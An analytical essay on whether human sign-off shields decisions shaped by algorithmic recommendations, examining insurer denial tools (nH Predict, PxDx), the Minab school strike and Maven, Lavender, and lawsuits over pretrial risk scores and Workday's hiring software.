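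The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth knew its model had a "90% error rate". This is the lawsuit's best-known number, but it is easy to misread: Potter explains that it is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed. The patients' lawyers now cite a figure of over 80% for prior authorization denials.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 90% (original complaint) | UnitedHealth denials that patients appealed |
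| Over 80% (2026 motion) | Prior authorization denials that patients appealed |
| About 10% (calculated from Potter's national figures for 2023) | All prior authorization denials by Medicare Advantage insurers, appealed or not |

The last row comes from 3.2 million denials. Patients appealed about 12% of them and won more than 80% of those appeals, or roughly 307,000 known reversals. The true share of wrong denials could be much higher than the known reversals show, because nobody reviewed the other 88%. It could also be far below 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Sick and elderly patients may be unable to appeal even a plainly wrong decision. UnitedHealth's lawyers note that patients receive a detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if they appeal.

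In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that the 80% figure is true of its own prior authorization denials and says the allegation appears to rely on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. The filing does not give the company's own rate. The original complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a sixtieth of the national rate Potter reports, so the two figures cannot describe the same group of denials.

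Even a reliable reversal rate would not measure nH Predict's error rate, because appeal reviewers decide whether the patient qualified for care, often using new records, not whether the tool predicted the right number of days. If UnitedHealth's account is correct, a high reversal rate would mean that its doctors often make the wrong decision, which would be a serious problem for the company but a different one from what the plaintiffs allege.

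### Lokken v. UnitedHealth through 2026

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and according to Potter, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Other patients and families joined the suit and say their coverage ended after about 8 to 19 days. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whom UnitedHealth denied benefits because of nH Predict.

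On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth states in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make its decisions, and the judge said the question was whether the company had kept that promise.

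The ruling makes the sign-off defense central to the case. UnitedHealth must show that clinicians made the decisions. Neither the ruling nor the documents specify how much a doctor may rely on a prediction, or on a coordinator with a target, before the decision stops being the doctor's. Similarly, the Wisconsin court did not define "determinative" in *Loomis*.

The contract claims also change what the patients have to prove about influence. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes measuring damages by how much members overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review, with ordinary compensation for the breach as an alternative. Under the overpayment theory, a patient might recover something even if a careful doctor would have made the same decision. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars courts from awarding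 damages that would require them to second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the named patients alone and the question of whether the tool had replaced doctors in their cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce much more, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

- documents on how nH Predict works, what benefits the company expected and whether it was designed to supplant doctors' decisions, though not its source code or data
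- documents on any savings in post-hospital care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017
- documents on how the company's internal AI review board oversaw the tool

The company must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The staff records matter most here because they should show whether the adherence target existed as reported and what happened to people who missed it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth had until April 29 to comply.

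The 2026 public filings contain far more about which documents UnitedHealth must produce than about what those documents show. Druga's account of the reports that accompanied referrals until May 2023 is the most useful new evidence about reliance. Judge Elkins left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and no court has certified a class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the patients to seek certification by December 31, 2026, and sets a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

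### Cigna and the 1.2-second signature

PxDx is a much simpler tool. It lists procedures and the diagnoses Cigna accepts as reasons for each. If a bill pairs a procedure with a diagnosis not listed for that procedure, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a doctor. It does not make predictions or learn from past patients.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." According to Potter, the patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

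Review time is stronger evidence here than in most cases. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. The average could include only a few careful reviews. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on 1% of the claims, those 3,000 would have received two minutes of review each and the rest none. The Utah judges who approved warrants in a median of three minutes took 150 times as long as Cigna's average. Automation bias hardly describes this, since a doctor who never opens a file has formed no judgment for the software to influence.

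Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It also says that the check happens after treatment, so a denial does not stop anyone from getting care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with corrected codes.

The point about timing is fair. A patient affected by PxDx has usually had the test and faces a bill, while a patient who loses a nursing facility bed may go without care. But the tool's simplicity does not show that a doctor made the decision. The doctor's signature adds nothing if matching two codes is enough to settle a claim, and if some patients have good medical reasons for an unlisted test, the doctor needs to open the file to find out. In either case, whoever wrote the list made the decision.

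When patients sued in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, Cigna also raised a different defense, disputing the tool's involvement by saying it could not confirm that PxDx had affected them. A 2025 ruling let part of the case continue, and Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a suit much like *Lokken*.

UnitedHealth has the better argument on the quality of review if its doctors read each patient's records, as it says they do. It does not state in its filings how long these reviews take. Logs of when medical directors opened and closed each file would help settle the question, as would records of how often they approved more days after a coordinator referred a case.

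### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on group data or "supplant" a provider's decision-making, and regulators may inspect it.

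The law requires the doctor to review and consider the patient's medical history, which a doctor who denies a claim in 1.2 seconds has not done. It covers reviews after treatment as well as before it, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to record what the doctor opened. A regulator who sees only a signed denial therefore cannot tell whether the review took place. The law also does not mention staff targets, so an insurer could have a doctor read every file in full while a target for coordinators determines which files the doctor gets.

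Arizona passed a similar law in 2025. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely "solely" on recommendations from any other source. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as it does in police policies on face matches.

These state laws probably don't apply to patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Five of the *Lokken* claims failed for the same reason. Federal law also limits state control over many employer health plans.

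The federal agency that runs Medicare addressed predictions like nH Predict's more directly in guidance from February 2024. It told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer needs that level of care. This test depends on the patient's condition, not on who signed the denial. It would bar a doctor from ending a stay just because the predicted days had run out, but it would not stop a prediction from prompting the reassessment, or a coordinator from sending the doctor a file with little information in order to stay within 1% of the predicted days.

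## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Bloomberg later reported that the Maven Smart System, software that the U.S. military uses to plan strikes, had recommended the site as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't establish how much the recommendation influenced the decision. The military has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

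### The strike

A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Fifteen of the children were six years old. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, also counts at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. The highest total given by Iranian officials is 175 or more.

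In September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission described the school as clearly identifiable and the weapons as Tomahawk cruise missiles. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story published by Gulf News, reports that the mission ruled out both an errant missile and spillover from an attack on the military compound next door. On this account, the mistake was in the choice of target.

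The White House and the State Department rejected the finding, which is not legally binding. The U.S. government has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) and directs the war, said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

### What Maven does and where people decide

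Maven, made by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes an attack route and weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and compares it to a food delivery app that recommends dishes.

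Accounts differ on the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used inside Maven. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarized documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude and Maven together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has publicly shown what, if anything, Claude contributed to the recommendation about the school.

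For a fixed site such as a naval base, people make decisions long before the strike. Analysts judge what each building is and record it in a database. Military lawyers examine CENTCOM's target list, which the military has compiled over decades. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A commander then decides whether to strike, and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. American doctrine also includes an optional check, called target vetting, of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether CENTCOM used it before this strike.

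### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside the Revolutionary Guard's compound. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). A label that was reasonable in 2012 was therefore wrong several years before the war.

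An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, which also found that staff had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

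EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes what people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. According to them, some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the system had cut the time needed to draw up a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

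Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The cuts had begun well before the war. Wes Bryant, an Air Force veteran who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, lost his job there in the spring of 2025, according to a ProPublica article reposted by Newswav.

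According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform warned that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date. The sources said that senior officers, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it and that this contributed directly to the strike.

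The report that the organization trusted its software too much is compatible with the report that it ignored the software's warnings. A recommended target helps a planner who has to find a thousand by morning, while an alert about old intelligence creates more work. Staff who are short of time may accept the recommendation and dismiss the alert without thinking hard about either.

These accounts are consistent with each other, but they come from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame to another office or to the software. The news organizations may also have shared sources. The stale label is the best supported part of the accounts, because several outlets reported it separately and the satellite images are public. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much has less support, because it is a judgment about other people's thinking and nobody has published a log or a count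 to back it up.

### The defense

Petraeus said at the NDTV World Summit on October 23 that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. He once led CENTCOM, so he knows how it chooses targets, but he left the army in 2011. Bloomberg's reporting does not contradict him. It described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

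The government's statements have been more guarded. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. CENTCOM would not tell reporters whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May Cooper called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that President Trump said on June 24, "I don't think it was us."

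The U.S. government, like UnitedHealth and Spain's Interior Ministry, gains little from the human sign-off defense, because the commander, the analysts who kept the records and the officials who cut the civilian-harm staff all worked for the government. The defense is more useful to Palantir and Anthropic, which had no authority to order an attack.

The military holds the evidence that could test these claims and has been slow to release it. An independent investigator sent findings to CENTCOM in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. An official told CNN the release had been delayed since then because the military needed to examine layers of mistakes going back years. As of early July, commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. In October,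 Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on November 3. The findings were still unpublished on November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

### What the human decision settles

If a commander approved the strike, that approval was a but-for cause of the deaths, though not necessarily the only one. The table lists the reported links and, for each, what would probably have happened if it had gone differently.

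| Change to the chain | Would the school have escaped? |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note reaches the official database | Very probably, since the military removes known schools from its list |
| Officers act on the alerts about old intelligence | Probably, since newer images showed a wall and a separate entrance |
| Civilian-harm specialists assess the site | Probably, if they have time to search public sources |
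| The commander refuses to approve the target | Yes, at least that day |
| Maven does not recommend the site | Unknown, since planners may already have had it on an older list |

Any one of the safeguards in the first four rows could have saved the school. All of them had to fail for the strike to go ahead, so everyone involved can truthfully name somebody else whose care would have prevented the deaths. The commander can cite the database, the database staff can cite the ignored alerts, and the officers who ignored them can cite the missing specialists, but this doesn't clear any of them.

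Dividing the strike into shares, such as 60% human and 40% machine, also makes no sense unless someone explains what the shares measure. If four failures were each necessary, fixing any one would have prevented all of the deaths, not a quarter of them.

The last row is different because there may have been two ways for the site to reach the commander. If Maven's recommendation was the only way, it was as necessary as the commander's approval. If the site was also in an existing war plan, the recommendation may have made no difference to whether the commander considered it. The answer depends on how the target list was built, which Petraeus's statement does not address.

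The approval is also a poor candidate for a superseding cause. The commander presumably believed the building was military, and that belief came from the same stale record that Maven used. In Hart and Honoré's terms, the decision was free and deliberate but not informed about the most important fact, that the building was a school.

In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on each target. U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Unlike the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, that interval is not a review time,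 because many people worked in parallel and could have checked fixed sites days or years earlier. Logs of how long reviewers spent on the Minab site would be much better evidence.

### Would the strike have happened without AI?

There is a serious argument that the strike would have happened without Maven. People had created the wrong label several years before the war began and failed to correct it. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said the compound was probably on CENTCOM's list as a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is neither. The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that an old contingency plan contained an aim point on the building, set before it became a school. In that case the military could have hit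 it without Maven.

Such a mistake has precedents. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, who has advised the U.S. government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", which can happen without AI.

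AI might even have caught the error. Public sources showed a school at the site, and Albergotti reports that a search of Iranian business listings was enough to find it. Software that compared the target list with online maps could have flagged the building for a person to examine. CENTCOM seems to agree. It has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

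Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. But this weakness does little to support blaming Maven for the Minab strike, because the system apparently passed on a label that people had given the building rather than mistaking a school for a barracks in a photograph.

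The argument has two weaknesses. Albergotti wrote in March, before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and his sources were largely describing how the military usually selects targets. They did not claim to know how this one was chosen. More importantly, the argument covers only one way Maven could have mattered. Even if the site was on an older list, the software may have changed how many targets the military struck at once and how carefully people checked them.

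A hypothetical example separates these effects. Suppose that one listed site in 1,000 is civilian and that reviewers catch half of these errors. A campaign against 2,000 sites would mistakenly hit one civilian site on average. A campaign against 13,000, the number of targets that O'Connor gives for the war's first month, would hit 6.5. If reviewers were also hurried, or trusted the software, and caught only a fifth of the errors, the number would rise to 10.4. The share of wrongly listed sites is the same in all three cases. Lewis similarly warned that AI which simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

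This evidence covers a whole campaign and does not show that speed or misplaced trust led to the strike on the school. If the base was an active missile site, planners would probably have wanted to hit it on the first day however fast they were working. Slower planning would have given them more time to look at the neighboring building, but staff had already reviewed it several times in peacetime without changing its label.

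The strike therefore very probably would not have happened without the old record. It is plausible but unproven that Maven contributed. The Pentagon could narrow the uncertainty by publishing when the site first entered a strike plan, who opened its file in the last days before the strike, and how many of Maven's other recommendations reviewers rejected. The number of rejections would be most useful for sites with equally old intelligence. If reviewers rejected most of those recommendations, the claim that they trusted the software too much would look weaker.

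### Lavender and the first Maven strikes

The influence of a recommendation is easier to see in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said that the army approved wide use of the system after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were marked by mistake.

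The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. If that is accurate, the system is closer to the record-keeping behind the Minab strike than to a risk score. If the officers are right, many people became targets only because of their rating, much as Porcha Woodruff became a suspect only because of a face match, and checking that someone is male does not show that he is a militant. The two accounts disagree about what the analysts did, and a written rule requiring verification does not show whether they followed it.

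Maven was used in strikes earlier than most people knew. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by Airwars and The Intercept, describes one in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim. On Shabibi's account, the strike needed both the detection and the commander's order, and the human order does not reduce the software's role.

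The study mainly covers Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after AI entered American targeting, and found no evidence that AI made strikes more accurate or reduced harm. This counts against the claim that such tools protect civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, which could have raised the toll on its own. The early algorithms also searched drone footage for people and vehicles, a different task from recommending a fixed site in Iran. The number of strikes that Maven aided is still classified, so outside researchers cannot compare them with similar strikes that the military planned without it.

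## Lawsuits against the makers of recommendation tools

The human sign-off defense is most useful to the maker of a tool, which can say that the customer chose how to use the tool and that the customer's employee made the decision. Two American lawsuits test this argument. In New Jersey, a mother sued the foundation behind a pretrial risk tool after a man released before trial allegedly killed her son, and she lost. In California, job applicants are suing the software company Workday over tools that rate their applications, and a judge has let much of their case continue.

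### Rodgers v. Christie

On April 5, 2017, New Jersey state police arrested Jules Black and charged him with being a felon in possession of a gun. A court released him the next day without requiring money bail. Three days later he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. Rodgers's mother, June, claimed that the court had released Black because of his low score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool that Dane County tested in its randomized trial.

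She sued the PSA's developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, under a New Jersey law that makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. She argued that the PSA was defective because it did not count gun possession or sex crimes as signs of risk.

The law does not define "product", so the courts used the definition in the Third Restatement of Torts. It covers tangible goods distributed commercially, and other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. In *June Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, Judge Joseph Rodriguez of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled in June 2019 that the PSA was not a product. He described it as a nine-factor rubric that gives judges information and guidance, and added that the First Amendment protects such guidance as speech.

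In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed for two reasons. The foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, which Rodgers had not contested on appeal, and a formula for estimating risk is neither tangible property nor anything like it. A company that sells its tool could not use the first reason, but the second would cover most risk scores. The opinion is not binding precedent.

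### Did the judge's discretion matter?

Neither of those reasons concerns the judge who released Black. Judge Rodriguez accepted the sign-off defense, but only as an alternative ground for dismissing the case. He wrote that a judge's discretionary decision about detention "in every case, creates an obstacle for finding proximate cause", because New Jersey judges must consider much besides the score and may reject the recommendation. The Third Circuit expressly declined to consider this point, so *Rodgers* is not an appeals court ruling that a judge's decision clears the maker of a risk tool. Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) mentions the product ruling but also quotes Judge Rodriguez's statement that the PSA "merely informs" the judge's decision.

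His reasoning about the alleged defect is persuasive. The police had arrested Black for having a gun, so the judge would have known about the gun even though the PSA did not count it. But "in every case" is too broad. A judge can be free to reject a recommendation and still release someone because of it, as some Kentucky judges did.

Evidence about how often a score changes a judge's decision would have been a better basis for the ruling, though it might have led to the same result. In Dane County, letting commissioners see the PSA raised the rate of signature bonds only from 85% to 89% in cases where it recommended them. If seeing it never led a commissioner to decide against a signature bond in those cases, about 4% of the bonds depended on the recommendation. The figure for New Jersey could be quite different, because its law required judges to consider the score and had replaced a system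 built on money bail. Still, Rodgers would have needed strong evidence about Black's own hearing to show that the score probably changed the outcome.

The foundation could also have argued that the killing was a superseding cause. A deliberate crime by a third person usually fits that description better than a judge's release order does. Rodgers could have replied that the foundation should have foreseen violence after release, because the PSA is meant to predict it.

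The courts did not consider whether a maker could be liable for carelessly designing a risk tool, because Rodgers did not dispute that her other claims depended on the product claim. The judge's discretion counted against holding the foundation liable, but Rodgers could not have sued the judge for damages either, because American judges have absolute immunity for their rulings.

### Mobley v. Workday

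In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley has a finance degree and says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been turned down every time.

In a 2025 brief, Workday defended its recruiting software by comparing it to Microsoft Word, an off-the-shelf product that customers use as they like. Workday said that customers can turn off or ignore the AI features, that every application remains available for a person to read, and that the customer makes the hiring decision. It also said the software can reject people automatically only under rules the customer has chosen, such as refusing anyone unwilling to relocate.

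The foundation in *Rodgers* won because its tool was guidance and not a product, whereas Workday insists that it sells a product and does not perform a service. Both positions allow the maker to say that someone else made the decision.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case. American discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed over part of a traditional hiring function, including rejecting applicants. Otherwise, employers could avoid the law by delegating hiring to another company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. According to *Workday AI Bias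 Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, it argued that a vendor may be an agent when an employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor administers.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. She allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. Mobley must still prove that the tools had this effect.

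One of his examples is an application he submitted at 12:55 a.m., which the employer rejected less than an hour later. The timing suggests that nobody read it, which weakens the claim that a person made the decision. But the timing does not show that AI was involved, because a simple rule set by the employer would have rejected the application just as quickly.

### Taking part in a decision

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join if they had applied since September 2020. Workday objected that nobody belonged in the group because its software does not recommend or screen applicants. In response, her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cited Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with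 the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

Workday also appeared to argue that a system does not recommend if it cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation. Judge Lin answered that Mobley's claim concerned participation in the decision, "a concept that is broader than auto-rejections". Under this reasoning, human sign-off does not defeat the claim, because if the software took part in choosing applicants and put older ones at a disadvantage, the plaintiffs do not have to show that it made the final choice. The case could also proceed collectively even though employers gave the ratings different weight, because all the applicants had allegedly competed "on unequal footing".

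That is a reasonable way to decide whether people can sue together, but it doesn't measure the tool's influence. An employer who turned the feature off, or never looked at the ratings, did not reject anyone because of them. The order was preliminary, and the plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard. It only let the court notify people who might want to join.

A vendor can also affect a decision through the order in which it presents applicants. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, who study blame for AI, point out that a ranking can in practice determine whom a recruiter evaluates, because it determines who appears on the first few pages. A recruiter who interviews the top 20 of 500 applicants has made a decision about those 20 but may never have seen the other 480. It would then be misleading to say that a person considered and rejected each of the 480.

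### The position in late 2026

Two rulings in mid-2026 had opposite effects on the plaintiffs' prospects. In May a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated the data, which made them privileged, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. In June Judge Lin let claims under California's employment law continue and ruled that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under that law unless its customer would be too. Lin dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes to the complaint that she had allowed.

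By September the plaintiffs were seeking class-action status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

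These objections are more serious than the general claim that customers decide. A feature that was switched off cannot have influenced the decision, and the plaintiffs have to prove that the tool disadvantaged older people.

Workday's other comparison is less convincing. The company says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail anyway, so this comparison could miss a large effect. Suppose the feature halves an older applicant's chance of an interview, from 4% to 2%. Someone who sends 50 applications to each kind of employer should expect 49 failures from those with the feature and 48 from those without it. Proper evidence would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, at employers with and without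 the feature.

Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether Workday was its customers' agent.

### The cat's paw

The closest older rule, the cat's paw doctrine, concerns biased recommendations from people. It is named after a fable in which a monkey talks a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws and the monkey eats the chestnuts. In an employment case, the monkey stands for a biased supervisor and the cat for an unbiased superior who acts on the supervisor's report.

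In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, the case of the fired army reservist, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a penalty such as dismissal, and the act is a proximate cause of that penalty. The employer is liable even if an unbiased superior makes the final decision.

Suppose a warehouse manager receives an application from a woman of 58. The hiring tool was trained on the company's past choices and learned to mark down long careers, so it rates her "low". The manager has nothing against older workers but trusts the rating and rejects her.

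| Step | In *Staub* | The warehouse applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Bias before the final decision | Two supervisors resented Staub's military duties | The tool marks down long careers, which older people are more likely to have |
| Intent | The supervisors wanted the hospital to fire him | None, unless somebody designed or set up the tool to exclude older people |
| Proximate cause | A vice president relied on their accusation | The manager relied on the rating, as the maker would expect |
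| Independent reasons | The vice president read his file but did not establish that the firing was justified apart from the accusation | Depends on what the manager finds in the application |

The last step works much the same way for a score as for a supervisor's report. If the manager opens the application and finds that the woman lacks a required forklift license, the manager has a good reason to reject her that is unrelated to the rating. But a manager who reads the application expecting a weak candidate may reject her for something vague, such as a lack of "energy". The rating may then still have caused the rejection, even though a person reviewed the file.

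The analogy to *Staub* fails because a score has no intent, and a maker that carelessly builds a biased tool does not intend the bias. Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday because Mobley had not alleged that the company meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. The causation standards also differ, since hostility need only be a motivating factor under the statute in *Staub*, while a claim of intentional age discrimination requires but-for causation.

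*Staub* held a hospital liable for the actions of its own supervisors, and the Court left open whether the same rule would apply to a biased report from a co-worker. A software company is further removed from the employer than a co-worker is, so an applicant who wants to sue it needs something like Mobley's agent theory.

Disparate impact is a better route than *Staub* for someone harmed by a biased score because it doesn't require proof of intent. *Staub* remains useful for its reasoning about causation, and Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in that case is even closer to *Mobley*. He argued that a superior who merely rubber-stamps other people's recommendations has effectively delegated the decision to them. But he would have protected employers that carry out a reasonable investigation, while the majority refused to make that protection automatic.

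### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the system's reputation. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

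*Clinicians Risk Becoming 'Liability Sinks' for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues, argues that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be held legally liable for the whole injury, even though the developers' choices contributed to it. Elish makes a related argument, but focuses mainly on who gets blamed rather than who pays.

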